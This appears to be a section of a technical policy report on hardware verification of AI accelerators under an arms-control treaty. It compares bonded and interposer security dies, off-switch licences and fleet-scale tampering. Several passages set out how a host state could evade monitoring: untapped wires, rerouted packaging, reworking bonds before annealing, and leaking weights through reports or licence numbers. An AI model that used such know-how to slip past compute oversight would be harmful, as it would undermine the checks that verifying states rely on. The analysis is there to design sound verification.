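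### Counting operations on an AI accelerator

A bonded die could count an accelerator's operations itself, whereas an in-line die must rely on the compute die's counters or an estimate.

Suppose an accelerator has 192 processing units and designers tap eight wires in each: one that signals the start of a matrix instruction and seven that identify its size and number format. The security die could use these signals to calculate how many operations each instruction involves. The design would need 192 × 8 = 1,536 taps, each with two posts, for a total of 3,072 posts.

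The table compares this with three alternatives. In the second and third rows, the compute die keeps four 64-bit counters in each unit and sends the totals either all at once or one bit at a time. The last row covers all 22 TB/s of Rubin's HBM traffic, on wires that each carry 2 billion bits per second. The areas are based on the practical densities from Tom's Hardware of 14,000 signals per square millimetre face-to-face and 1,500 face-to-back.

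| Signals tapped | Number of signals | Posts | Face-to-face area (mm²) | Face-to-back area (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight event wires per unit | 1,536 | 3,072 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Four counters per unit, all bits at once | 49,152 | 98,304 | 7 | 66 |
| Four counters per unit, one bit at a time | 192 | 384 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| All HBM traffic | 88,000 | 176,000 | 13 | 117 |

Counting operations would need so few connections that even a face-to-back bond, which AMD's accelerators already use, would be dense enough. Face-to-face bonding matters if the security die has to copy bulk data. Copying the HBM traffic would take 13 square millimetres of a face-to-face bond, whereas an in-line die on the interposer would need up to 43 millimetres of edge for the same traffic. The security die could not analyse all 22 TB/s of it, so it would have to sample.

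An interposer die could receive the same totals over a slow management link, because reading a 64-bit total from every unit a thousand times a second produces only 12 megabits per second. But the compute die would do the counting, and the security die could not check the result. With event taps, the compute die has to report only that each instruction has started, and the security die does the counting.

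The count would help assess the single-accelerator run that is hard to observe from the interposer. If the total stayed below 10^22 operations, the run would be under the monitoring threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A higher total would not prove that the accelerator had trained a model, because running an existing model uses the same matrix instructions. To distinguish training from running a model, the security die would need further evidence, such as the kernels or the pattern of reads and writes to memory.

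### Missing and false signals

The designers choose the taps before the compute die goes into production, and adding one later requires a new version of the die. A host could exploit any gap in what the taps cover. If they covered only the matrix units, for example, the host could run a prohibited workload on the accelerator's general arithmetic units, though much more slowly.

Valamehr, Sherwood and colleagues (2013) describe a general-purpose socket that different control planes can use in different ways in *A 3-D Split Manufacturing Approach to Trustworthy System Development*. They calculated that 128 sockets would add about 4.5% to the area of a very simple processor. The share would be smaller on a larger chip, but they consider sockets for every signal infeasible and recommend placing them on registers, control signals and shared buses. The security die would also need an accurate account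 of what each signal means, and on an accelerator much of that information is proprietary.

A compromised compute die is a harder problem. Huffmire, Levin and colleagues designed the control plane to withstand malicious software and accidental design flaws in the processor, but they excluded hardware Trojans. They acknowledged that on compromised hardware nobody can be sure that a post carries the intended signal. Valamehr and colleagues kept the same exclusion in their 2013 paper. They warned against expecting a trustworthy result from stacking a control plane on a processor riddled with Trojans and "bearing an unknown degree of resemblance to its design".

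Under a treaty, the host state may have authority over the compute die's designer, who could add a second, untapped start wire to each matrix unit. The tap would then show the unit as idle while it worked at full speed. Bonding therefore gives fuller coverage only if the verifying state has an independent reason to trust the compute die's wiring. Otherwise, an in-line die has an advantage even though it observes less. Nothing else depends on the copy that a tap produces, whereas another chip has to use the data that passes through an in-line die. The compute die can therefore disguise that data but cannot replace it with something unrelated.

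*3D Execution Monitor (3D-EM)* (Bilzor, 2011) describes a monitor that checks for behaviour the processor's design doesn't allow. Bilzor took a small open-source processor called the ZPU and listed its 23 internal states and the 112 permitted transitions between them. In simulation, about 50 connections carried control signals to the monitor, which checked every transition against the list. Bilzor then planted two faults. One raised an interrupt signal after a series of empty instructions, and the other jumped between two states that the design doesn't connect. The monitor caught both and raised no alarms on the unmodified processor.

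Bilzor drew up the list from the ZPU's design files, so a Trojan already in the files might have entered the list as permitted behaviour. In *Evaluating Security Requirements in a General-Purpose Processor* (2012), Bilzor, Huffmire and colleagues instead took their rules from the manuals for OpenRISC, an open-source processor more complex than the ZPU. They planted two Trojans in it. One gave an ordinary program operating-system privileges, and the other copied eight bytes from memory and sent them out through a serial port. Ten automatic checks caught both Trojans without false alarms and added 0.03% to the processor's logic.

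These experiments fall well short of what a treaty would need. The second one placed the checks in the processor's own design, and in both, the people who planted the faults also built the monitor. Bilzor, in *Defining and Enforcing Hardware Security Requirements*, acknowledges that the method guarantees detection only of Trojans that break a rule in the specification. A secret training run might not break any, because multiplying matrices is an accelerator's normal work and the offence would be hiding it.

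The method would be more useful if the rules compared several taps. Huffmire, Levin and colleagues suggest capturing the same value at different points in a circuit. On an accelerator, the security die could check that every result written to memory follows a recorded start signal, and that the number of starts is consistent with the data read and the power used. The designer of a dishonest compute die would then have to falsify all these signals consistently, but could not falsify a power measurement taken elsewhere.

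A more robust approach is to make the compute die depend on the signals the security die observes. Huffmire, Levin and colleagues describe a processor with two cores on the computation plane and the bus between them on the control plane. The cores can communicate only through the control plane, so a false signal would disrupt their computation. An accelerator's processing units could likewise exchange data through the security die. The verifying state would still have to rule out a hidden second bus, and the security die would have to be fast enough not to slow the accelerator.

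### Secrets the security die could expose

The control-plane papers assume that whoever buys the processor wants the security die, and they treat its deep access as an advantage. For a host state, the same access would make a back door more dangerous. The risks described here are inferred from what the circuits can do, since the control-plane experiments did not test them.

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, pass through the memory controllers and the matrix units whenever the model runs. Taps on the data wires would give the security die a copy of them. The 1,024 connections in the Pentium 4 design could carry the entire contents of a Rubin accelerator's memory in just over a second. A small security die could not store that much data, so a spy would also need a way to send it out.

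The host could therefore limit how much the security die transmits. At one kilobyte a minute, a single die would need about 1,900 years to send out a one-terabyte model. But 100,000 dies, each sending a different part, could do it in a week, so the limit would have to apply to the whole fleet. It would protect models much better than keys, because a 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes and would fit in one report.

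Leaving the data wires untapped is a stronger protection. In the counting example, the security die receives start signals and instruction types but never the numbers being multiplied. Fixed taps help the host here, because the parties can agree on a list of taps that no later software update can extend. General-purpose sockets would weaken this assurance.

Detailed timing can reveal secrets even without access to the data. The attack that motivated the cache monitor recovers a key from the pattern of cache use alone, and Gu and colleagues report that researchers have extracted encryption parameters from a chip's temperature profile. To protect against such attacks, the security die could report only totals for the whole accelerator over an hour or a day. Gu and colleagues propose something similar for built-in temperature sensors, which would give a combined reading that an attacker couldn't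 link to one part of the chip.

The parties would still disagree about which die should count the events. If the security die does it, the host has to trust that die to discard the details. If the compute die does it, the details never cross the bond, but the verifying state has to accept a count it can't check. A reasonable compromise is to tap individual event wires, count the events on the security die, and let the host inspect every report before it leaves the data centre. The host would notice an unusually long report but might miss a key hidden in the low digits of a count, so the reports should contain rounded figures in a fixed format.

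### Sabotage and read-only taps

A security die that can override signals can also corrupt the host's work. If it altered a few values during a long training run, the operators might blame their software or a faulty chip. If it can disable circuits, the verifying state could use it for a cruder attack, shutting down many accelerators at once during a crisis. Electrical damage is also possible. Huffmire, Levin and colleagues cite an attack in which a malicious design short-circuits a reprogrammable chip and destroys it. They advise designers not to include any post through which the processor could send excessive power or unwanted commands into the control plane. A host state would want the compute die protected from the security die in the same way.

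Read-only taps would provide most of it. The 2013 paper by Valamehr and colleagues describes circuits that let information flow in only one direction, such as an ordinary buffer. If the compute die had a one-way buffer on every tap and the taps were always on, the security die would not need to send it any commands, and the counting example would need 1,536 posts instead of 3,072. One-way taps don't protect secrets, because information still flows to the security die. They also don't prevent attacks through power or clock connections that the two dies share.

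Read-only taps would be enough for an agreement that relies on reports. If the agreement enforces limits, the designers could add a single control that stops the whole accelerator. The verifying state could still misuse this control, but the host would notice a stopped accelerator immediately, whereas it might never discover a subtle override.

If the processing units exchange data through the security die, the die has to send signals back into the compute die and could alter them on the way. This rules out the most robust defence against false signals. Encryption would not solve the problem, because the security die can't check data it can't read. Instead, the processing units could attach an authentication code to each message, so that the receiving unit would detect any change. The security die could then read or block the traffic but not secretly alter it, provided it didn't hold the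 authentication keys.

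## How hard each placement is to bypass

A bonded security die is very hard to remove in one piece, but a host state may not need to remove it to run a compute die without effective monitoring. The host could divert compute dies before anyone attaches a security die, have packages assembled with connections that avoid the security die, alter finished packages, or feed the security die false inputs. Nobody appears to have measured what any of this would cost, so the rankings in the table are inferences.

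| Bypass | What the host would need | Work for thousands of chips | Placement that raises the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted compute dies | Loose dies, memory and a packaging line | Small for each chip once the line is running | Bonded, if bonding happens where the compute dies are made |
| Altered assembly | Help from the interposer maker or assembly house | Almost none, because one design serves every package | Bonded, slightly |
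| Physical alteration | Specialised equipment, skilled staff and spare packages | The whole job again for every package | Bonded, mainly against a covert host |
| False inputs | Influence over the compute die's design or firmware | Almost none | In-line on the interposer |

### Diverted dies and altered assembly

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million unpackaged accelerator dies made by TSMC, in violation of export controls. A host that diverted dies from a treaty's supply chain would need packaging capacity and HBM, as Huawei did. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected HBM to limit Huawei's production by the end of the year, despite a stockpile of 13 million stacks. Inspectors who counted HBM stacks as well as compute dies would therefore make diversion harder under either placement.

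Bonding could shorten the period in which unmonitored compute dies exist. Manufacturers can bond individual dies onto a wafer before cutting the wafer. If the factory that made the compute dies also bonded the security dies to them, no unmonitored compute die would have to leave the site. Interposer assembly starts with loose dies, so somebody has to guard them until the package is complete.

How hard a bonded security die is to bypass also depends on which die is on top. A diverted compute die designed to sit underneath the security die could run in an ordinary package. If it was designed to sit on top, the host would have to replace the missing route for power and outside connections. For a side-by-side package, the host would need a new interposer with different wiring, which is a simpler job because a passive interposer has no transistors.

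An assembly house under the host's authority could also build the bypass into packages that look normal. Halder and Ray, in *Securing the Interconnect in Heterogeneous 3DICs*, warn that an untrusted interposer maker could secretly reroute signals and that a dishonest assembly house could alter vertical connections. On an interposer, the altered wiring could join the compute die directly to its neighbour. In a face-to-face stack, the pads of the two dies meet directly, so there is no separate wiring layer to redraw, but the assembler could leave some pads unconnected. Halder and Ray also point out that stacking hides the inner layers from inspection after assembly. The verifying state would have to compare sampled packages with the approved design.

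Even a correctly bonded security die can be removed and replaced until the final heating step, called annealing, makes the bond permanent. Adeia, which sells hybrid-bonding technology, reports in *Reworkable Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding Processes Enable Higher-Yield Semiconductor Integration* that dies can be replaced for up to seven days at room temperature and for a month or more in cold storage. Between 95% and 100% of the reworked structures passed electrical tests. An inspector who watched the right security die go on would therefore need to keep watching until after annealing.

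If the host can influence the compute die's designer, it can supply false inputs without any diversion or rewiring, and one successful deception works on every copy of the chip. An in-line die resists this better than taps do, because other chips have to use the data it checks. Bonding protects better against a host that tampers with the wires instead. Valamehr and colleagues argue that sending internal signals to a separate chip may expose them to tampering on the way. Wires in an interposer are less exposed than wires on a circuit board, but more exposed than joints between two dies.

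### Separating bonded dies

Microbumps are made of solder, so a host with the right equipment could melt them to detach the die and might keep it working. There may be a precedent. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* alleges that suppliers shipped HBM to China in packages with a cheap logic die, which export controls allowed, and that Chinese companies could then desolder the memory and recover it. SemiAnalysis suspects that the suppliers deliberately made this easy, and believes that the scheme stopped after SemiAnalysis exposed it. If the allegation is correct, an assembler can design a package to be easy to take apart.

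A hybrid bond has no solder that an attacker could melt to remove the security die. The insulator provides most of the bond's mechanical strength and covers about 75% of a typical bonding surface, according to *Origin of Voids at the SiO2/SiO2 and SiCN/SiCN Bonding Interface* (Nagano, Inoue and colleagues, 2023). A security die of 10 square millimetres would also have about 278,000 copper joints at a 6 µm pitch. Stacked dies are often thinned, which makes them liable to crack.

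Engineers measure bond strength as the energy needed to open a given area of the bond. Nagano and colleagues give 2.5 joules per square metre for silicon carbonitride, an insulator developed for bonding, a value they describe as equal to the strength of solid silicon. Bonds between layers of silicon dioxide, the more familiar insulator, are weaker. Chip Scale Review (2024) reports 3.08 joules per square metre for wafers given a weaker plasma treatment before bonding and 4.1 for wafers given a stronger one.

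These energies are tiny. At 2.5 joules per square metre, opening the bond under a die of 10 square millimetres would take 25 microjoules, about enough to lift a grain of rice ten centimetres. The difficulty is controlling where the break occurs. If the bond is as strong as the silicon around it, a crack is as likely to run through one of the dies as between them. Adeia states that nobody can separate annealed dies without damaging components.

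Gu and colleagues claim more broadly that removing a layer from a bonded stack always harms the chip's normal function, and that thinner layers strengthen this protection, but they offer no measurements. They also considered an attacker who opens a chip to learn its secrets, whereas a host state that openly breaks a treaty can sacrifice the security die as long as the compute die survives.

Manufacturing experience suggests that a compute die might survive the removal of a security die bonded to it. Nagano and colleagues removed all the silicon of one wafer in a bonded pair from the back, without pulling the bond apart, and left the bonded layers in place for analysis. Those wafers carried no working circuits, but *Temporary Direct Bonding by Low Temperature Deposited SiO2 for Chiplet Applications* explains that manufacturers who permanently bond dies to a carrier wafer later grind the carrier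 away, and the dies have to work afterwards. Unlike a carrier, a security die is not meant to come off, so the host would probably lose many packages while learning to remove it. Still, the claim that removal would destroy the compute die is too strong for a security die on top. It is more convincing for one underneath, because removing that die would also remove the compute die's power and outside connections.

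The same paper proposes a direct bond that is designed to be temporary, so the term "hybrid bonded" does not guarantee a particular strength. A verifying state would therefore need to check how the manufacturer made the bond.

Bonding helps more against a host that cheats covertly, because that host needs both dies to keep working. The security die has to keep signing reports, or inspectors will ask why they stopped. If the dies are soldered, the host could in principle move the security die to a decoy that runs permitted work, while the original compute die runs unmonitored elsewhere. Removing a hybrid-bonded security die would almost certainly destroy it, which would end the reports.

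### Compute dies that work alone

The strength of the bond matters little if the compute die can run without the security die, because an overt host could disable the security die without taking the stack apart.

The control-plane designs deliberately let the processor work without the security die, because a manufacturer that made every customer pay for security hardware would lose sales to a cheaper rival. Valamehr and colleagues required the processor to be "fully functional without an attached 3-D control plane". Under a treaty, a host that diverted the compute die or disabled the security die would immediately have a working accelerator.

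An in-line die on an interposer can be harder to bypass than a bonded die with read-only taps, even though it is easier to detach. If the in-line die stops, the traffic through it also stops, and the host has to build another route. With read-only taps, the compute die keeps running after the security die stops. That might be acceptable under an agreement that relies on reports, since missing reports would alert inspectors, but not under one that enforces limits.

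Designers could move some of the compute die's essential functions to the security die, so that the compute die would not work without it. Gu and colleagues describe a related practice called split fabrication, which divides a design between factories so that no untrusted factory has all of it. Face-to-face bonding would suit this because the two dies could exchange thousands of signals over very short distances. But the parties would have published the security die's design so that everyone could audit it, and a host with access to a chip factory could copy the essential functions, leave out the monitoring and fit the copies to diverted compute dies. Most of the cost would be in designing the first copy.

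A copy of the security die would lack the original's secret keys, so the original could hold a key that unlocks something the compute die needs. Petrie and Aarne consider encrypting the accelerator's firmware or its calibration data this way. They doubt it would stop a sophisticated adversary, who could unlock all its devices after obtaining the decrypted firmware once. One rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. An expiring licence is harder to defeat because the host has to keep obtaining new ones.

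### Embedded off-switches

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into the compute die. Each block performs a simple task the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops when its allowance of operations runs out.

The allowance is zero when the chip powers on. To obtain more, the block generates a random number and sends it to an outside authoriser, which signs the number with a private key to create a licence. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry, then adds a fixed amount to the allowance. Each operation uses one unit. An old licence cannot be reused because the block has since generated a new random number.

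Because of the redundancy, the host would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the tasks they perform, whereas a single weak point is usually enough to defeat a security system. Petrie suggests placing the security transistors right beside the essential ones, so that any attempt to alter a block risks breaking the chip. The design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, mainly by a secret billion-dollar project outside government. Resisting a nation state is a more ambitious goal.

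The blocks would be small. A compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. They would also take up 0.5% of the area if they were packed as densely as the rest of the chip, and should stay below 1% unless they were less than half as dense. Arranging so many blocks in the chip's layout could be harder than finding the area for them.

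Petrie's design has no separate security die, but its licences could tie one to the compute die. The treaty's authorities could keep the private key for signing licences and issue a licence only after receiving a satisfactory report from the accelerator's security die. Each security die could sign its reports with a different key. Having the security dies issue the licences themselves would be simpler but less safe. The public key is part of the compute die's printed pattern, so every die from the same masks would have the same one, and every security die would need the matching private key. A host that extracted that key from one package could license its whole fleet.

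This arrangement would work with either placement. A 128-bit random number from each of 10,000 blocks comes to 160 kilobytes, which even the slow sideband of a UCIe link could carry in less than two milliseconds. Bonding would make one form of cheating harder. A host might connect the security die to an idle decoy while passing it random numbers from an unmonitored compute die, to obtain licences for the wrong chip. Sending the numbers directly across the bond could rule this out.

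The random numbers would worry the host, because it can't distinguish them from encrypted secrets. Petrie acknowledges that they may raise fears of data theft and puts the output at about 10 kilobytes, which fits a chip with roughly a thousand blocks. With 10,000 blocks and two licences a day, 100,000 accelerators would together send out 32 gigabytes daily, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in about a month.

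The larger problem is that the blocks require trust in the compute die. If some arithmetic units or data routes have no block in their path, the host can adapt its workload to use only those. Petrie therefore calls for an audit of the chip's layout to confirm that several blocks control every path, and for auditors to take apart and image a sample of finished chips. Embedding the blocks loses the easier audit that a separate security die offers. Moving the blocks to the security die would not help, because the host could replace them along with the die.

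The blocks defend well against a host that buys honestly made accelerators and tries to unlock them, but poorly against one whose own companies design the compute die, unless the verifying state can inspect the whole layout. Ansari judges that hardware off-switches still need research and development.

### The cost across a fleet

Petrie and Aarne expect the scale of a physical attack to depend on how often it succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each device takes. The number of devices needed depends on the training run. The table assumes that Rubin accelerators run at 40% of their peak 8-bit rate for 100 days. It also assumes a workshop that frees five accelerators a day and destroys another five in the process. The workshop's figures are illustrative, since Petrie and Aarne consider the true cost per device difficult to estimate.

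| Size of run (FLOP) | Accelerators needed | Packages used | Workshop time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 17 | 34 | 4 days |
| 10^25 | 165 | 330 | 5 weeks |
| 10^26 | 1,650 | 3,300 | 11 months |
| 10^27 | 16,500 | 33,000 | 9 years |

Having to do slow, unreliable work on each package would seriously hinder a run of 10^27 operations but hardly hinder one of 10^24, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Petrie's target of 10,000 chips also corresponds to very large runs, about 6 × 10^26 operations on the same assumptions. To enforce a low limit, the verifying state can't rely on tampering being difficult and has to notice when a few dozen accelerators are missing or altered.

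Against a covert host, the standard is tamper evidence across the whole fleet. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signal that all is well, and that inspectors investigate any that stop sending it. They note that an operator could report a few altered devices as lost. This is plausible because hardware often fails. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. Most such faults don't destroy an accelerator, but an agreement should still require the host to hand over failed packages. Diverted compute dies would never appear in the declared fleet. To find them, inspectors would need a registry like the one Ansari describes, which tracks each chip from fabrication to destruction.

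The compute die has to stop working before an overt host can free it. One approach is to detect the attack and destroy the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne discuss three ways to do this: capacitors that release a damaging voltage, one-time switches spread through the compute die, and a reactive material that burns the chip's surface. The capacitors need no change to the compute die, so they would suit either placement. All three depend on sensors detecting the intrusion in time. In April 2025, four commercial devices held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware, and nobody had publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still think nation states could probably defeat the best enclosures.

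Licences can stop the compute die even if nobody detects the attack. If the blocks are sound, the die stops once its allowance runs out, even if the host has destroyed the security die and every sensor. The host could keep computing until then, and Petrie recommends licences that last for days so that a network failure doesn't halt legitimate work. The political difficulty is greater, because whoever can withhold licences can shut down another state's accelerators, which Ansari expects many states to find unacceptable. Petrie would require several parties to sign each licence, which protects against a stolen key. But if every party must sign, any one of them can stop the fleet, and if only a few must, the host may find enough allies to keep it running.

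## Building, testing and running the two dies separately

Every defence against bypass assumes that the package contains the security die the parties agreed on, and that the compute die can't interfere with it. Both are easier to ensure if the parties can build, test and run the security die separately from the compute die. The two dies are separable at a stage if one party can complete that stage for the security die, and repeat it when something goes wrong, without the compute die or its design files. The five stages are design, fabrication, testing, assembly and operation. An interposer die is more separable than a bonded die at most of these stages, but two of its apparent advantages, an older manufacturing process and cheap repairs, hold only for some designs.

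### Design

Engineers often design the dies of a side-by-side package independently and then mount them on the interposer, according to the Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap's *Co-Design for Heterogeneous Integration* (2026), an industry forecast. For a security die, the two design teams would have to agree on the link, the supply voltages, and the die's size, height and position, but they would not need each other's layouts. *Network Design for Wafer-Scale Systems with Wafer-on-Wafer Hybrid Bonding* (2026) says that interface circuits at both ends of a link between neighbouring dies translate protocol, frequency and voltage. They take up space and power, but they let the dies run at different speeds and voltages.

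If the link follows a standard, one audited security die could serve accelerators from several makers. The UCIe Consortium says version 3.0 of its standard is fully compatible with earlier versions, so an older security die should also work with newer accelerators. But BTW Media found only specifications and demonstrations of interchangeable dies, and no evidence of repeatable purchasing or volume production. A treaty would probably have to require accelerator makers to include a standard port.

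Even then, some details would differ between accelerators. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) considers a similar monitoring die for safety-critical systems and notes that UCIe doesn't specify the packaging technology and that designers still have to allow for bump pitch. The accelerator maker would also have to document what its counters and messages mean.

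Bonding requires much closer agreement, because every pad in a face-to-face bond needs a matching pad at the same coordinates on the other die. The read-only version of the counting design would need 1,536 agreed positions for its taps, besides those for power and ground. If the accelerator maker moved a matrix unit in the next version, the taps would move too, and the security die would need new wiring. The designers could keep the security die's transistors unchanged and redraw only its last metal layers, so auditors would have to recheck only those layers.

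The two teams would also have to agree on voltage and timing, because bonded joints behave like the upper metal layers of a chip and normally have no interface circuits. The Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap says that stacked designs still have no standard way to represent their layers, vertical connections and bonding interfaces. Until one exists, the teams would probably have to exchange detailed layout files, which accelerator makers treat as trade secrets.

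UCIe has included a standard for vertical connections, UCIe-3D, since version 2.0. In *UCIe 2.0 Specification*, Das Sharma explains that it covers pitches from 9 µm down to about 1 µm, but both dies must have the same pitch. Das Sharma concedes that this falls short of plug-and-play. TSMC's hybrid bonds went from 9 µm to 6 µm in two years, so a security die made for one generation wouldn't fit the next. In Das Sharma's example, UCIe-3D joins the data networks of two dies, so it could standardise bulk data transfer, but probably not the taps on individual event wires that are the main reason to bond a security die.

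### Fabrication

An older manufacturing process would be cheaper, and it would suit a treaty because more countries have factories that can run it. Huffmire and colleagues give the example of a control plane with 500-nanometre features on a processor with 90-nanometre ones. A security die to be mounted on an interposer arrives finished, with its microbumps in place, so the process that made it matters little to the assembler.

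An in-line die would need a process modern enough for fast links, which reduces the choice of factories. To carry all the traffic that leaves a Rubin package, it would need about 5.5 millimetres of edge with links running at 64 GT/s, 11 millimetres at 32 GT/s, and 88 millimetres at 4 GT/s, the slowest rate in the original UCIe standard. A square die of 10 square millimetres has a perimeter of less than 13 millimetres, which is too short for links at 4 GT/s. A die that only receives reports over a management link could use a much older process.

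Bonding reverses this advantage. UCIe-3D spreads its traffic over so many wires that each runs at 4 GT/s or less, through circuits as simple as an inverter. A bonded die could therefore handle heavy traffic with fairly slow transistors. But older processes usually run at higher voltages, so the designers might have to add converters.

The surface of a bonded die is harder to make than its transistors. *Hybrid & Fusion Bonding* (Pleschke and Dragoi, 2026) describes how customers of EV Group, a maker of bonding equipment, prepare it. They deposit an insulator on the finished wafer, heat it to drive out trapped gas, and polish it until the roughness is below half a nanometre. The copper pads must sit 3 to 5 nanometres below the insulator's surface, because the copper expands and closes the gap when the bonded dies are heated to between 300 and 400 °C. A pad one micrometre thick grows by about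 5.5 nanometres between room temperature and 300 °C. The pads may never touch if they start too low, and they hold the insulators apart if they start too high.

The bonder also has to agree on the thickness and internal stress of the security die before the factory makes it, because both affect how the die bends during bonding. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues, 2026) explains that a die thinned to 50 µm or less can bend so that its centre touches first and the bond spreads outwards, pushing out the air. But this bending also stretches the die and moves its pads out of line. A die that curves the other way keeps its pads better aligned but traps air.

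The agreed factory could learn to do all this, or it could send nearly finished wafers to the bonding site for the last layers. The second option requires less of the factory but lets the bonding site add wiring to the security die. Woychik and colleagues, several of whom work for the packaging company NHanced, describe a business model they call Foundry 2.0, in which a packaging company combines parts from several conventional manufacturers. This widens the choice of factories but doesn't relax the tolerances. For pitches below 10 µm, they still call for "total design up front with the fab".

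### Testing

If the parties can test the security die alone, they can reject bad dies before wasting compute dies on them. Testers press fine needles, called probes, against a die's contacts to power it and exchange signals with it. Das Sharma reports that testers can probe ordinary bumps but not microbumps, especially as pitches shrink towards 25 µm, and recommends probing other bumps instead. An interposer die could have a few larger test pads connected to built-in test circuits.

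According to the roadmap, probing only some of a die's contacts limits the current the die can draw, so it can't run at full speed during the test and may fail later in the package. A small security die draws little current, so this should affect it less than a compute die.

UCIe 2.0 also lets testers reach a die after assembly by sending messages through neighbouring dies, even if the die has no package pins of its own. This route would be unwise for a security die if the messages had to pass through the compute die. A separate management port needs only four bumps and is fast enough for tests and reports.

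On a die meant for bonding, a test probe can leave a mark far deeper than the few nanometres that the bond tolerates. The manufacturer can put test pads away from the bonding pads, or test the wafer first and add the bonding layer afterwards to bury the marks. The second method can miss faults introduced after the test. UCIe-3D also reduces the protection against static electricity, and removes it at pitches of 3 µm and below, because the circuits must fit under the pads. Careless handling could then destroy a good die.

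Dust makes it hard for inspectors to handle dies before bonding, because a single particle about a micrometre across can leave a gap in the bond. Adeia (2023) recommends a clean environment of roughly ISO class 6, which allows about a thousandth of the dust in ordinary room air. An inspector who opened a container of tested dies could ruin the whole batch, so the last check would have to happen in the bonder's cleanroom. According to the roadmap, stacked dies will be tested mainly after bonding until about 2030.

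### Assembly and split manufacturing

Two bonded dies can come from different factories. Valamehr and colleagues (2013) compare several ways of adding security functions to a processor from an untrusted factory. Security software is cheap but slow and easier to tamper with. A trusted factory could make the whole processor, but at a higher price and not for every project. A security co-processor on the circuit board can come from a trusted factory, but it can't observe the processor's internal signals. Valamehr and colleagues favour making a security die in a trusted factory and having a third site bond it to a commercial processor.

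They contrast this with a US intelligence research programme in which one factory would make the transistors and another would add the wiring. Passing unfinished wafers between factories was still a research problem, whereas joining finished dies already worked. Later experience supports them. Pleschke and Dragoi report that manufacturers have long bonded wafers from different production lines to make image sensors in high volume. According to TechSearch International (2025), Sony has also bonded individual dies of more than 400 square millimetres at a 6 µm pitch, so a security die large enough to cover much of a compute die may be feasible.

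But separate manufacture only moves the need for trust to the bonding site. Valamehr and colleagues specify that the dies are joined "in a trusted facility". A government running its own programme can choose that facility, but under a treaty the host and the verifying state would both have to accept it. A dishonest bonder could substitute another security die, keep some compute dies, or report good pairs as scrap. The bonder would also learn from the pad positions which signals the security die taps. Inspectors would have to count the dies that enter and leave, and each security die should carry a secret key from its own factory so that it can authenticate itself after bonding.

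The assembler of an interposer package has similar opportunities, but the parties could shorten the step they have to watch by keeping the security dies in the verifying state's custody until everything else is in place. This would require changing current practice. In TSMC's usual sequence, dies go onto the interposer while it is still part of a wafer, and the assembler then encases them in resin. Unless the package left an open space for the security die, that die would still have to be attached at the same site before the resin, even if it went on last.

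### What a faulty security die costs

Security dies will sometimes fail, and the manufacturer loses more money if it can't save the compute die. Woychik and colleagues calculate the yield of a stack by multiplying the yields of its parts and of the bond. If all compute dies work, 2% of security dies are faulty despite testing, and 1% of joints fail, then 0.98 × 0.99 = 97.02% of pairs are good. A manufacturer that can't rework joined pairs would therefore lose about 30 compute dies in every 1,000, about 20 to faulty security dies and 10 to failed joints.

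Rework before the final heating step would save most of the compute dies with failed joints. If rework succeeds 95% of the time, Adeia's lower figure, the manufacturer would lose only half a compute die on average to the ten failed joints. But the copper pads connect electrically only during the heating step, so a test of the whole pair comes too late to replace a faulty security die, and the manufacturer would still lose about 20 compute dies to faulty security dies.

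| Arrangement | Compute dies lost per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Bonded, no rework | 30 |
| Bonded, failed joints replaced before heating | 20 |
| Interposer, no rework | 30 |
| Interposer, 80% of failures repaired | 6 |
| Interposer, with a spare security die | 1 |

The last three rows assume the same fault rates and one compute die per package. The 80% repair rate is only an illustration. Solder can be remelted, but a die is much harder to remove once resin has set around the microbumps. The best evidence that removal works on finished packages is the alleged recovery of HBM in China. Including a spare security die is safer. If the two dies fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.0298², or about one in 1,100. The spare needs its own wiring, and the package must be able to isolate the faulty die. According to the roadmap, spare connections should likewise be cheaper than finding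 and repairing faults as connection counts reach the millions.

Without rework or spares, the interposer can be the more expensive placement. If a package like Rubin's had two compute dies and two in-line security dies, 5.9% of packages would fail. Those failures would scrap 59 of every 1,000 compute dies, along with about 235 HBM stacks. A manufacturer that bonds security dies to compute dies can test the pairs before adding any memory. The interposer assembler could do something similar by attaching and testing the security dies first, but would then lose the benefit of attaching them late.

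Rejected parts are also a security risk. If a manufacturer bonded 100,000 compute dies, about 2,000 working ones would end up attached to a faulty security die. With read-only taps, many of those could still be used in unmonitored accelerators. Only 34 would be enough to build 17 two-die accelerators, which could complete a run of 10^24 operations in 100 days. Inspectors would therefore have to see the rejects destroyed.

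### Operation

Once the accelerator is running, the security die should not need anything that the compute die can withhold. Huffmire and colleagues start from the principle that a component is no more trustworthy than the components it depends on. Their 2010 paper lists what a stacked security die might depend on its processor for, including power, timing, communication with the outside, computation and memory. Heat creates another dependence, since an overworked compute die can overheat its neighbour.

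The table applies their list to a security die in three positions. In a face-to-face stack, only the lower die can reach the package through its own TSVs.

| Need | On the interposer | Bonded underneath | Bonded on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Own package connections | Own TSVs | TSVs through the compute die |
| Outside communication | Own package connections | Own TSVs | TSVs through the compute die |
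| Clock | Own clock | Own clock, except at the taps | Own clock, except at the taps |
| Memory | Own, or encrypted storage elsewhere | Same | Same |

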